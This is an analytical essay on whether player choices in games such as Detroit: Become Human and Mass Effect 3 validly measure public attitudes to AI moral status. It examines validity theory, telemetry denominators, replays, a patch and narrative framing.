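# Whether choices in games and interactive fiction validly measure public attitudes to AI moral status

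## What AI moral status is and what a valid measure of attitudes to it would show

Some video games, interactive stories and online dilemmas let people decide whether an artificial mind goes free, whether it survives, or who dies in its place. Developers and researchers can count these decisions, and commentators sometimes treat the percentages as public opinion on the moral status of AI, meaning whether an AI matters morally for its own sake. That interpretation is sound only if the decisions validly measure people's attitudes to that question.

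In the game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), an android named Chloe greets players on the main menu and chats with them between sessions. After players finish the story once, Chloe tells them that she has learned from watching them play and wants to be free, according to the games site Twinfinite. They can let her leave or keep her in her job. Keeping her means erasing her memory, according to *How Chloe Became Human* (2021), a collection of production notes from the game's studio, Quantic Dream.

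David Cage, the game's writer and director, recalls in those notes that a large majority of players let her go. He concluded that the studio had managed to make players care about Chloe, which is a claim about the craft of one scene. To conclude that most people think AI deserves its freedom would go further, because that claim covers machines other than Chloe and a public that has mostly never encountered her.

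### Why such data appeal

Choice data, meaning records of which option people picked, can be collected in huge numbers and at low cost. Quantic Dream counts millions of answers to the optional 13-question questionnaire that Chloe gives players, whereas Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a representative group of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. A studio that already logs what players do pays almost nothing to record one more answer. A game may also reach people who ignore all survey invitations. The Moral Machine, a website that presented visitors with dilemmas about self-driving cars, had much the same advantages.

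The vividness of the scenes may matter more than the numbers. A questionnaire item about AI systems with subjective experience is abstract, and many respondents have never thought about the subject. Quantic Dream filmed Chloe in close-up and wrote her lines to respond to the date, the player's country and what the player had been doing in the game, so the player has a history with her by the time she asks to leave. That history might help players reach a considered judgement or might equally just bias them in her favour, and nobody can tell which from the count.

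### Moral status and sentience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity with moral status as one that matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. Hurting a dog needs a justification, unlike cutting up a fingernail and throwing it away. If the dog has moral status, part of the reason is the dog itself, regardless of how its owner feels. On non-utilitarian accounts, hurting the dog without good reason also wrongs it. Utilitarians don't need the idea of wronging an entity, because they hold that it has moral status when its interests must be counted in deciding which action is best. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) calls anything with moral status a "moral patient".

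Many philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees. There might be a very weak reason not to kill a fish, for example, and a nearly absolute prohibition on killing a person. A player who lets Chloe go may place her moral status anywhere between the fish's and the person's.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, distinguishes it from consciousness in general, which requires only that there be something it is like to be the entity. A being that saw colours and followed arguments but never felt pain, pleasure or any emotion would be conscious without being sentient. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans. McClelland assumes sentientism, the view that an entity has moral status if and only if it is sentient, and acknowledges that this is controversial.

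The view that moral status requires sentience is controversial. Long and colleagues take seriously the possibility that what they call robust agency, which rests on certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions, could also give an AI moral status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*. They start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which a sense of justice and a conception of the good to live by are enough for full standing in questions of justice. Neither capacity requires feelings, they argue, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims on the rest of us, though they do not think any current system qualifies. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have states that function like good and bad feelings, calls it plausible and widely accepted that sentience is enough for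 moral status, but allows that other things may be enough too.

This dispute affects what a count of players' choices can show. One player might let Chloe go because she seems to suffer on the menu screen, while another might do so only because they think she has plans of her own and nobody should stand in her way. Both press the same button, but the second player has expressed no view on whether she is sentient.

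Researchers also use these words in different ways. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, define sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which is broader than the capacity for good and bad experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience", intending the phrase to cover both consciousness and sentience. Two similar questionnaires may therefore be about different capacities, and players have to supply their own definition when a game doesn't give one.

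### Five things a choice could express

Letting Chloe go is compatible with at least five states of mind, and a person can hold almost any of them without the others.

A player might believe that some AI in the real world is sentient now. The scene gives little evidence of that, since Chloe is a character in an invented future, played by human actors. It is much easier to believe that AI could become sentient one day, and a person can believe this while being certain that today's chatbots feel nothing. Dreksler and colleagues separated these two beliefs by asking some respondents how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience at the time of the survey, in 2024, and then how likely it was for 2034 and 2100. They also asked how likely it was that this would never happen.

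Neither belief settles what people would owe a sentient AI. Long and colleagues explicitly leave open how much such systems would matter, what would be good or bad for them, and what they and humans would owe each other. Someone could think it wrong to cause an android pain but see nothing wrong with its staying in its job. To measure views on this, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to imagine being confident that an AI had subjective experience, and to say what protections, rights and responsibilities it should have. Because the question is conditional, even a respondent who thinks such an AI impossible can answer it.

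Sympathy for one character also differs from a belief about its moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring an entity's moral status from the strength of someone's reasons to treat it well. A parent, for example, has a special reason not to harm their own child, on top of the reason everyone has, but the child next door has the same moral status. Players who have spent a whole game with Chloe may likewise feel that they owe her something they would not owe a stranger's android. Players may also have reasons unrelated to the character herself. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it could make people cruel to each other, and a player could refuse to wipe a human-looking character's memory for a similar reason while thinking of her as a piece of software. Pauketat and colleagues drew a related distinction in their questionnaires, measuring how people saw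 the one AI in a short description separately from their moral consideration for AI in general.

Support for a law depends partly on its costs, its enforcement and the interests of everyone else it would bind. A player moved by Chloe may not want courts to hear claims on behalf of software, while a player who was unmoved and is sure that machines feel nothing might favour a ban on products that imitate suffering. Dreksler and colleagues ask policy questions separately, as do Pauketat and colleagues.

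The option to keep Chloe is just as ambiguous. So many players complained about losing her for good that Quantic Dream released a patch to bring her back after a while. A player who foresaw the loss could have kept her out of fondness.

### Attitudes and the three kinds of validity

People who study public opinion are usually interested in a single act for what it shows about attitudes. Albarracin and colleagues (2005), in *The Handbook of Attitudes*, cite a definition by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken as perhaps the most conventional. It describes an attitude as a psychological tendency that shows itself when a person evaluates something with some degree of favour or disfavour. By this definition, letting Chloe go expresses an attitude to AI only if a fairly stable evaluation lies behind it, one that would show up again with a different question and in a different situation.

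Researchers can't observe a tendency directly, so they infer it from things they can observe, and validity is how well founded that inference is. Psychologists developed the theory for tests of personality and ability. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account. It defines a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and assume their test performance reflects. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects that attribute and not something else. The share of players who free the android Chloe has construct validity as a measure of concern for AI to the degree that players free her out of that concern and not out of curiosity about the other ending.

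Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If the Chloe choice had it, players who let her go would be more likely than other players to say, in a well-tested questionnaire, that deleting a sentient AI is wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) warns that the other measure needs validation of its own, because two measures with the same flaw will agree. For example, choices in two games could agree because their androids are equally lovable.

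Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts later attitudes or behaviour. If the Chloe choice had predictive validity, players who let her go would be more likely than other players to sign a petition for AI welfare rules a year later.

As well as agreement, a researcher looks for evidence that a measure does not track things it is not about. If the players who free Chloe are the same ones who spare every person and animal in any game, the choice measures a gentle style of play rather than an attitude to AI moral status. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes to the church that was checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference between the groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale. A perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because the scale was meant to measure attitude, and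 some people attend without enthusiasm while some believers stay at home.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree. We can therefore judge how valid the Chloe choice is, rather than simply whether it is valid, and only after specifying the attitude it is meant to measure.

### How a measure can be reliable and invalid

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it and nothing relevant has changed. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale, according to how much the methods being compared differ. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. They argue that scores on every test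 reflect both the trait and the method, so some of the pattern in people's scores comes from the form of the test, whatever its subject.

Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to show how measurement errors behave. If h is the true height and ε is the random error in one reading, the reading is h + ε, and the average of many readings approaches h as long as the measurement is unbiased. If the person wears the same boots every time, each reading is h + b + ε, where b is the height of the heels. The average then approaches h + b, so taking more readings does not remove the error caused by the boots.

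Players in the menu scene may free Chloe for reasons other than concern for AI for its own sake. Suppose a share p of players have that concern and all of them free her, while a share q of the remaining players free her for some other reason. The total share who free her is then p + (1 − p)q. If p is 10 per cent and q is 70 per cent, the total is 73 per cent. If p is 50 per cent and q is 46 per cent, the total is also 73 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general the total alone cannot determine both p and q. A larger sample would make the total more precise without separating the two.

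### The chain from a recorded choice to a policy

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that anyone who uses a test score to make a decision should write down and check every inference between the two. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* applies this method to health questionnaires, and Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply it to simulator tests of medical trainees. An examiner who relies on such a test assumes that the score captures the performance, that the tasks in the test represent the whole range of tasks, that a trainee who does well in the simulator will do well with patients, and that all this justifies a decision about the trainee. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Cook and Hatala add that educators usually want to know how someone performs in real life rather than in a simulation. Most people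 who cite game statistics in an argument about AI are likewise interested in real life rather than the game.

The chain for a choice about an artificial mind has seven links. Cage's conclusion about emotional involvement depends only on the first two, but a proposal to write players' verdicts into law depends on all seven.

1. The recorded choice has to be what readers take it for. A player who replays a scene to see the other outcome might appear in the count once, twice or under the last option tried.
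2. The reason for the choice has to be the attitude in question. Plot, rewards, the wording of the options and the wish to play a certain kind of hero all compete with it.
3. The choice has to survive real stakes. Freeing Chloe costs a player some company on a menu screen. Giving up money, or a service one relies on, for the sake of an AI is a harder test.
4. The people who answered have to resemble the public. Chloe's request reaches only those who acquired the game and finished it.
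5. A result from one country has to hold in another before anyone speaks of what "people" think. Quantic Dream knows the country behind each questionnaire answer and nothing else about the person.
6. The answers have to forecast later behaviour, such as how people vote or what they buy, if the claim is about what the public will do or accept.
7. The step from fact to policy needs an argument of its own. A flawless measure would establish what people think about AI, and a legislature or an AI developer would still need a reason to act on it. Cook and Hatala offer a parallel from medicine. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because acting on the result often does patients more harm than good. For monitoring patients after treatment, the same test remains useful.

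## What a game's choice statistics record

Several steps turn a player's button press into a percentage that someone can quote, and each step affects what the percentage means. *Detroit: Become Human* is a convenient game for tracing these steps because it shows players its own statistics, which several researchers have studied. It also has a large audience. Quantic Dream announced 15 million sales in the press release *Detroit: Become Human Surpasses 15 Million Units* (2026).

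The story takes place in 2038, and the player controls three androids in turn. Kara, a housekeeper, tries to get a girl named Alice away from a violent father. Markus becomes the leader of an android uprising. Connor helps the police hunt "deviants", androids that have developed feelings and free will. He can end up joining the deviants. The Chloe who greets players on the menu takes no part in the story, but another android of her model appears in one of Connor's scenes.

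### From a button press to a percentage

Choice statistics come from telemetry, the automatic log of player actions that a game sends to its developer. An entry might record that a particular player chose to save a fish in a particular chapter. *Detroit* turns these entries into "world statistics". After each chapter, players see a flowchart of the path they took and can display the percentage of players who took each branch. These percentages cover people worldwide who have played the chapter and connected to the PlayStation network (Holl, 2019, *Rise of the machines*), so they exclude anyone who has only played offline.

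In the first chapter, Connor walks into a hostage scene and can find an exotic fish floundering next to a broken aquarium. Holl reports that in August 2018 the statistics showed that 70 per cent of players had examined the fish, 64 per cent had saved it and 6 per cent had left it on the floor. Because 64 and 6 add up to 70, these figures appear to be percentages of everyone who played the chapter. Of the players who examined the fish, 91 per cent saved it. The other 30 per cent of players never examined it, and some of them may not have noticed it. The 64 per cent figure therefore does not show that more than a third of players refused to help.

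The choice of denominator matters even more when an earlier decision determines who reaches a scene. Suppose that 1,000 people play a chapter in which a damaged android can ask the player to hide it from the police. Only the 600 players who were polite to the android in an earlier chapter reach this scene. Of those, 450 hide it and 150 turn it away. The 450 are 75 per cent of the players who faced the request, but 45 per cent of everyone who played the chapter. A journalist could use the same data to report that three-quarters of players protect androids or that most players don't.

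Neither figure shows how all 1,000 players would have responded to the request, because 400 of them never received it. Those 400 had been rude to the android earlier, so they would probably have been less willing to hide it. If 100 of them would have done so, the share for all players would be 55 per cent.

Many scenes in *Detroit* appear only for some players. Holl found that players can't reach entire sections without making the right choices in much earlier storylines. All three main characters can die, and when Kara or Markus dies, that character's story ends while the others continue. A percentage from late in Markus's story therefore describes only players who kept him alive that long, and keeping him alive may reflect how they play or how they feel about androids.

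### Replays

The game encourages people to replay it and choose differently. For *Individualized Communal Experience*, Lagrange (2023) surveyed 268 players, mostly from online fan communities, and 83 per cent had replayed the game, five times on average. Committed fans probably replay more than most players. But Lagrange also quotes David Cage, the game's director, as saying that a little over 50 to 60 per cent of the studio's players replay at least one branch and that 3 to 5 per cent see everything its games contain, which requires taking both sides of every important decision.

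If 300 of the 450 players who hid the damaged android later replay the scene and turn it away to find out what happens, the result depends on which choices the developer counts.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Share who hid the android |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's first choice | 450 of 600 | 75% |
| Every recorded choice | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Each player's latest choice | 150 of 600 | 25% |

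A player's first choice is usually the best guide to what they thought was right, because they made it before they knew the outcome. Holl did not know which of a player's choices *Detroit* counts, or how many players its percentages represent. Lagrange notes that nobody has published how the flowchart data are processed. Cage's figures suggest that the studio can identify people who start the game again, so it could presumably publish first choices separately.

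Lagrange's survey indicates the size of the problem. One question was about a scene in which Connor can shoot a Chloe android or refuse. Of 219 people who replayed the game, 191 had refused the first time and 28 (13 per cent) had shot her. Of the 211 who remembered both choices, 92 reversed their choice in the second playthrough. At most 28 of those 92 had shot her the first time, so at least 64 had spared her and then shot her when they replayed. The share who shot her therefore rose from 13 per cent to at least 30 per cent. The change was larger for Kara's relationship with Alice. Nearly everyone kept Kara close to Alice at first, and by the same arithmetic at least two-thirds made her distant the second time.

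These players had not necessarily changed their minds about androids. When Lagrange asked why they replayed, 71 per cent wanted to discover parts of the flowchart they had missed, and 69 per cent wanted to change a few key decisions to get a different story. The 42 per cent who regretted some of their choices and wanted a perfect playthrough had something closer to a moral reason. Some players were responding to the statistics themselves, as 17 per cent replayed to pick the least popular options and 7 per cent to pick the most popular. The published percentages can therefore influence later ones.

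A log entry may not represent one person's decision. In Lagrange's survey, 31 per cent of respondents had played while friends watched. Quantic Dream's *Detroit, with a twist* describes an extension for the streaming site Twitch that lets an audience vote at pivotal moments in the PC version. The streamer can follow or ignore the vote, but the game receives one choice either way.

### What Holl and Melzer found in the world statistics

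Despite these gaps, the world statistics are the largest body of data on how people treat the game's androids, and Holl set out to analyse them systematically. The first obstacle was collecting the numbers, because the game shows a branch's percentage only to someone who has played that branch. A researcher therefore has to play out every possible outcome at least once.

Holl planned for three trained coders to judge independently which decisions were "ethically notable". That term, from the game scholar José Zagal, covers situations that challenge a player's understanding of an ethical system or create moral tension between the player's goals and those of the story. The coders would also note how many options a decision offered, whether it affected humans or androids, whether it had a time limit, and which android the player was controlling. They would then assign each moral decision to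 one of six areas: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity or liberty. Holl could then compare how many players chose options that upheld a moral value with how many chose options that violated one.

Holl and Melzer (2021), in *Moral Minds in Gaming*, classed 73.21 per cent of the game's decisions as morally relevant, and many of those concerned harm or authority. This is a share of the decisions the writers put into the game, not of players, so it doesn't show what players chose.

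Holl and Melzer found that players tended overall to choose the moral options. Moini (2024), in *Morality, AI, and Humanity in Detroit*, a student essay that cites the study, gives the figure as 62.24 per cent and describes it as a share of players. It is more likely an average across decisions, because the world statistics do not link one person's choices together. The flowchart would look the same if every player took the moral option about 62 per cent of the time or if 62 per cent of players always took it and the rest never did.

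Players leaned further towards the moral option under time pressure. One possible explanation is that their first impulse in this game is kind, and a countdown leaves less time to think of reasons against it. But the game times only some decisions, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. Writers may well put countdowns on scenes where someone is about to die, and the decent option may be easier to spot in those scenes. *Detroit*'s statistics don't show which explanation is right, although *Kill or Spare*, a laboratory experiment with 101 people playing the same game, also found more moral choices under time pressure.

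*Moral Decision-Making in Video Games* (Holl, 2022) reports that players' choices also varied with the android they controlled. If the same people behave differently as Connor than as Kara, the percentages at least partly reflect the role.

### Why kindness to androids need not be concern for AI

Holl and Melzer also found that players were more likely to take the moral option when nonhuman characters were involved. Of all their results, this one comes closest to evidence of concern for AI, but it has several other possible explanations.

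The player is an android throughout the game. Other androids are often allies, and humans are often the owners or police officers who threaten them. Lagrange's participants reported making choices to benefit their favourite character fairly often, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7. Choices that favour androids could therefore reflect a preference for one's own side, which would produce the same pattern in a game about elves and orcs.

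The scenes also differ in much more than whether the characters are human or android. Kara's owner is violent towards her and his small daughter, and a player who treats him badly may be reacting to the violence. To isolate the effect of being an android, a researcher would need pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the character is human, and the world statistics contain none.

The result also depends on what the coders count as moral, which includes respect for authority and loyalty to a group as well as avoiding harm. In principle, an android who obeys an order to hurt another android could therefore score as upholding a moral value. The overall result does not measure how much of the good behaviour towards nonhuman characters consisted of sparing them pain.

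Even a player who spares an android for its own sake may not be making a judgement about real machines. In the story, deviants have feelings, so the player doesn't have to decide whether a machine could. Holl argues that their appearance and their part in the story lead players to perceive them as social agents equal to the human characters. If so, players who are kind to androids are treating them roughly as they would treat human characters, and we learn little about how they would treat a chatbot or a warehouse robot.

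### Chloe's questionnaire

In *Detroit*, Chloe asks players about machines directly in a 13-question questionnaire on the main menu. According to Quantic Dream, the first ten questions reveal nothing about the plot. Two more become available once the player finishes the game, and the last also requires that Kara was present in a particular late scene. Chloe offers an unanswered question on three visits in a row, then switches to another for the next three. Players can also open the questionnaire themselves from the menu.

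The tenth survey question is whether machines could one day develop consciousness. The studio's account of the survey gives no percentages, so the figures here come from *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018), a copy of the results on the gaming site GamingPH. As of 21 June 2018, about a month after the game's release, 71 per cent had answered yes, 13 per cent no and 16 per cent that they did not know. This unofficial copy is a weak source for a number that people might quote as public opinion, and it doesn't include the number of respondents.

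Answers given just before the game's release allow a partial check. Only reviewers and YouTubers had played it by then, and CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported some of their answers, but not those to the question about consciousness.

| Answer | Reviewers and YouTubers, before release | Players by 21 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Would consider a relationship with a human-looking android | 63% | 65% |
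| Would let an android look after their children | 50% | 50% |
| Would let a machine perform emergency surgery on them | 79% | 73% |
| Think technology could become a threat to mankind | 79% | 72% |
| Think machines could one day develop consciousness | not reported | 71% |

The two groups' answers are close, which suggests that GamingPH copied the numbers correctly and that the results were fairly stable. This doesn't show that either group represents the public, because both consist of people who chose to play a game about sympathetic androids and then to answer questions from one of them. The gaps of six and seven points are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people answered. If there were 200 reviewers, chance alone could move their figure on surgery by about six points in either direction.

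Even if the 71 per cent figure is accurate, it measures only whether people think machines could become conscious, not whether they think a conscious machine could suffer or what anyone would owe it. None of the first ten questions is about whether it is possible to wrong an android. Some are about what an android or a machine could do for the player, such as childcare or surgery. Believing that machines could become conscious also doesn't imply goodwill towards them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43 per cent of them thought both that machines could become conscious and that technology could become a threat, because 71 and 72 add up to 143.

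Quantic Dream knows only which country each answer came from, so nobody can check the respondents' ages or whether those who believe in machine consciousness were also the ones who let Chloe go. Comparing that belief with that choice would have been a simple test of convergent validity, using two measures from the same game. Anonymity protects players, but it also prevents researchers from using the millions of answers to interpret the game's best-known choice.

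### How freeing Chloe removed the interviewer

The plot also weakens the questionnaire. Chloe asks the questions, and Quantic Dream confirms that if a player lets her go at the end, she is no longer there to ask them the next time. Players who had put off the first ten questions will not hear them from her again. The questionnaire is especially likely to miss people who play the whole story in one sitting without returning to the menu, because it skips straight to one of the last questions for them, and they reach the end without Chloe having asked about consciousness.

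Players who free Chloe drop out of the survey, and that choice may be related to their answers. Suppose 1,000 people finish the game and 800 of them free her. Of those 800, 80 per cent think machines could become conscious, compared with 50 per cent of the 200 who keep her, so the true figure for all 1,000 is 74 per cent. If 40 per cent of each group answer before the ending, the survey records 296 yeses out of 400, which is also 74 per cent. Chloe then asks the remaining 120 players who kept her, and 60 say yes. The total becomes 356 out of 520, so the result falls to 68 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

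These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or in the opposite direction. There would be no effect if people who freed Chloe held the same views as those who kept her, or if nearly everyone answered early. Measuring it would require a record of when each person answered and what they later did with Chloe, which the studio's anonymous data do not appear to include.

### The large majority and the patch

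Quantic Dream's public evidence about the choice is Cage's recollection that a large majority of players let Chloe go. He gives no percentage or date and doesn't say which players he is counting. Chloe asks only after the credits, so the majority is most naturally read as a share of players who finished the game. Cage told Lagrange that more than 75 per cent of people who start one of the studio's games finish it, compared with 15 to 20 per cent across the industry. If that is right, an unusually large share of those who started the game faced the choice, although the remaining quarter may include many who disliked the story or its androids.

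The choice also changed soon after release. At first, a player who freed Chloe got an empty menu screen and no more conversations with her. Baker-Whitelaw, in a critical article for the Daily Dot, calls this a mild punishment and says the ethical choice was obvious in a game about the oppression of androids. Many players still objected to losing her. Guillaume de Fondaumière, then the studio's co-chief executive, asked on Twitter whether people who had freed Chloe would like a new one, and the games site Attack of the Fanboy reports that the response was overwhelmingly yes.

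On 10 June 2018 the studio announced a patch that would let players acquire "a brand new model" while their original Chloe stayed free, according to PlayStation LifeStyle (2018). Taking the replacement was optional. Cage later gave a slightly different account, in which the patch allowed Chloe herself to come back after a while instead of giving the player a second android.

Under either description, players who knew about the patch could free Chloe and still have a Chloe on the menu, whereas freeing her had previously meant losing her company. We would expect more of these players to free her even if attitudes to androids stayed the same. A percentage that combined both periods would average two different choices, and would depend partly on how many people had bought the game before the patch came out.

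The demand for a replacement is also choice data, and it seems at odds with the majority's decision to let her go. Baker-Whitelaw takes it as a sign that players had missed the point of the story and wanted their servant back. A kinder interpretation is that they missed a character they liked. The people who voted in the Twitter poll may not have been typical of those who had freed Chloe, and neither record includes anyone's reasons. A commentator could report broad support for android freedom from the menu choice alone, or a wish for another android's company from the Twitter poll alone.

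## How story, rewards and role-play shape players' choices

In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), a science-fiction role-playing game by BioWare, players decide whether a species of machines survives. BioWare has published figures on players' choices twice, eight years apart, and the two sets differ greatly.

The machines are the Geth, who were built by the Quarians and have been their enemies for centuries. Game Rant explains that a surprise attack by the Quarians drives the Geth into an alliance with the Reapers, giant machines that periodically wipe out the galaxy's civilisations. The player is Commander Shepard, a human officer who needs every available fleet to fight the Reapers. On the planet Rannoch, a Geth companion named Legion asks to upload Reaper code that would give all Geth true intelligence. Tali, a Quarian companion, objects because her people's fleet is attacking and the improved Geth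 would destroy it. The Quarians die out if Shepard allows the upload, and the Geth die out if Shepard stops Legion. Some players can instead talk the Quarians into calling off the attack, and then both peoples live.

| Outcome | 2013, original game | 2021, remaster |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 36% | 80% |
| Sided with the Geth | 37% | 11% |
| Sided with the Quarians | 27% | 8% or 9% |

The 2013 figures come from Petitte's PC Gamer article *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*, and the 2021 figures come from reports on an infographic that BioWare posted on Twitter. For the Quarians in 2021, Kotaku Australia gives 8 per cent, but AIPT's *Almost all of you played a paragon Shepard in Mass Effect* and the fan-written Mass Effect Wiki give 9. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 100.

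The share of players choosing peace with the machines more than doubled in eight years, but many of the players in 2013 could not have chosen it, however much they wanted to. The increase therefore doesn't show that support for peace more than doubled. Petitte treated the numbers as preferences, writing that the Geth had "earned more favor" than the Quarians.

### How players unlock peace

Peace depends on what the player did many hours earlier, partly in the previous game. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, Tali and Legion must both be present on Rannoch with their full standing, which requires a saved game carried over from *Mass Effect 2*. A player who starts with the third game meets an exiled Tali and a substitute for Legion, and can only choose which of the two peoples will die. Shepard also needs a high reputation score and must have completed a particular side mission, and the player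 needs at least five of the seven points in a hidden tally.

| Earlier action | Points |
|---|---|
| Destroying the "heretics", a Geth faction that sided with the Reapers | 2 |
| Saving Tali from exile without revealing her father's experiments on Geth | 2 |
| Settling a quarrel between Tali and Legion | 1 |
| Completing a mission to find a Quarian admiral | 1 |
| Saving that admiral | 1 |

Four of the seven points are for acts that someone concerned about machines might well refuse. The alternative to destroying the heretics is to reprogram them, which earns nothing, so a player who does that needs every other point on the list. A player who also reveals the experiments can reach three points at most, which rules out peace. Reprogramming a mind against its will is not obviously kind either, so a thoughtful player could choose either option. Researchers cannot tell from the Rannoch log whether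 a player lost the peace option through such scruples or never cared about peace.

Players can lose the peace option without knowing why. In *Question about Priority Rannoch quest*, a thread on the publisher's forum, a player who had carried over a save with what they thought were the best choices asks why the only options are Tali's death or killing Legion. Another user first asks whether the player destroyed or reprogrammed the heretics. TheGamer's guide to the peace ending recommends destroying them, though it concedes that this might seem morally questionable.

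### Why peace rose from 36 to 80 per cent

The remaster, *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*, contains all three games, so players can easily carry one story through from the beginning. In 2013 many people owned only the third game or had lost their old saves. This difference alone could account for the whole rise from 36 per cent in 2013 to 80 per cent in 2021. If 45 per cent of players in 2013 were able to make peace, and 80 per cent of those players did so, the overall rate would have been 36 per cent.

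Nobody has published the real share, but Push Square (2013) gives a rough indication, reporting that 64 per cent of players never met Wrex in *Mass Effect 3*. Wrex is a companion from the first game who can die there, and a new game started without a save treats him as dead. In the remaster, 94 per cent of players kept him alive in the first game. If players in 2013 did so nearly as often, most of those who never met him must have lacked a save carried over from the first game. This evidence is imperfect, because peace requires a save from only the second game, and some people who never met Wrex would have had one.

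Experience and guides probably contributed to the rise too. BioWare released its figures about ten weeks after the remaster went on sale, when returning fans, who already knew how the story ended, likely made up a large part of the audience. In an opinion piece on the figures, TheGamer argues that players of the remaster know which options are correct and look up the rest on their phones, even when the answer doesn't suit the Shepard they are playing. Guides also existed in 2013, so they can't explain the rise by themselves. But they are much more useful to someone starting all three games than to someone who reaches Rannoch without a save from the previous game.

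The figures also cover different groups. Kotaku Australia notes that the 2013 figures describe people who finished the game, and that the 2021 figures don't separate newcomers from people who have played the trilogy a dozen times, or show whether several attempts were by the same person.

The remaining possibility is that players had grown fonder of machines. The players who took a side offer a rough test. In 2013, 64 per cent of players took a side, and 58 per cent of those chose the Geth (37 of the 64 points). In 2021, 20 per cent took a side, and 55 per cent of those chose the Geth (11 of the 20 points). The split between the Geth and their makers hardly changed, while the share choosing peace more than doubled. This isn't conclusive, because the few who still took a side in 2021 may be unusual. But the figures show no sign of a shift towards the machines, and the rise in peace has a good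 explanation that doesn't require one.

Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart* (2021) interprets players' choices as signs of kindness. Its writer, Rachel Kaser, notes that 93 per cent of players spared the queen of the rachni, an insect-like species that had once nearly destroyed galactic civilisation. She doubts that so many did so only because they knew the queen would later become an ally. Kaser may be right that most players are unwilling to commit genocide. But she also notes how easy it is to lose Wrex by saying the wrong thing, and concludes that players "made certain they wouldn't", and players who make certain of an outcome have often looked up how to get it. Nor were the same players consistently kind, since 68 per cent of them punched an annoying reporter when they could have calmly answered her questions.

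Kindness and foreknowledge can both influence the choice, since a player needs a reason to look up the peaceful ending. The 80 per cent figure shows that most players preferred an ending in which neither side died out and both fleets joined the war. A player could want that ending just as much whether they thought of the Geth as equipment or as people.

### What the writers decide for the player

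A game's design affects results most directly when it locks an option, but it can also influence players who have every option open to them.

A game's writers decide whether its machines have minds and can confirm this to players, whereas users of real chatbots get no such confirmation. *Detroit: Become Human* makes it fairly clear that deviant androids feel. In *Mass Effect 3* the question is more open at first, because Legion asks for the code to give the Geth something they lack. If the player makes peace, Legion attains what the Mass Effect Wiki calls true sentience and individuality before dying to spread the code, so the story rewards trusting players by proving them right.

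The androids' appearance also matters. Bubnowska (2025), in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?*, observes that *Detroit*'s androids would be indistinguishable from humans without a small light on the head, and links this to the finding that people empathise more readily with those who resemble them. Her clearest example is Alice, the girl in Kara's care. Kara and the player both believe Alice is human until near the end of the game, when they learn that she is an android. Nearly everyone in Lagrange's survey kept Kara close to Alice the first time they played, but most of the affection behind that result began as affection for a child they believed was human.

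A game's writers also decide which side is to blame for a conflict. Bubnowska describes how *Detroit* contrasts decent androids with humans who are cruel, lazy or addicted, including a man named Zlatko who kidnaps and tortures androids. In her view, it is natural for a player to side with the androids given this contrast. In *Mass Effect 3*, the Quarians attack the Geth first. A player who favours the Geth may be siding with the party under attack, and might have sided with the Quarians if the Geth had attacked first.

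### Perspective and attachment

In *Detroit*, the player controls androids and sees nearly everything from their side. Lagrange asked players how much they had felt in each character's shoes, on a scale from 0 to 7, and the averages were 5.61 for Connor, 4.92 for Markus and 4.84 for Kara. These scores are high, but most respondents were fans. *Mass Effect 3* is the better test of concern for machines in this one respect, because its player character, Shepard, is human, so players who saved the Geth were not protecting their character's own kind.

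The choice on Rannoch is also a worse test because it is a choice between friends. A player who allows the upload without making peace watches Tali throw herself off a cliff. A player who stops the upload has to shoot Legion. People who played the second game have spent dozens of hours with both characters. Those who skipped it meet only Legion's substitute, with whom they share no history. The same choice is therefore emotionally harder for some players than for others, and the published percentages combine them all.

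Players openly say that liking a character affects their choices. *It's a Terrible Choice to Make but Also a Necessary One* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) reports a written survey in which 30 players described moral decisions in games, and interviews in which 11 players watched recorded scenes. One player said of a decision in the fantasy game *Skyrim*: "We ended up choosing to kill the character we liked the least". Others found a choice painful because they liked everyone involved. A likeable android benefits from this attachment in the same way as a likeable human.

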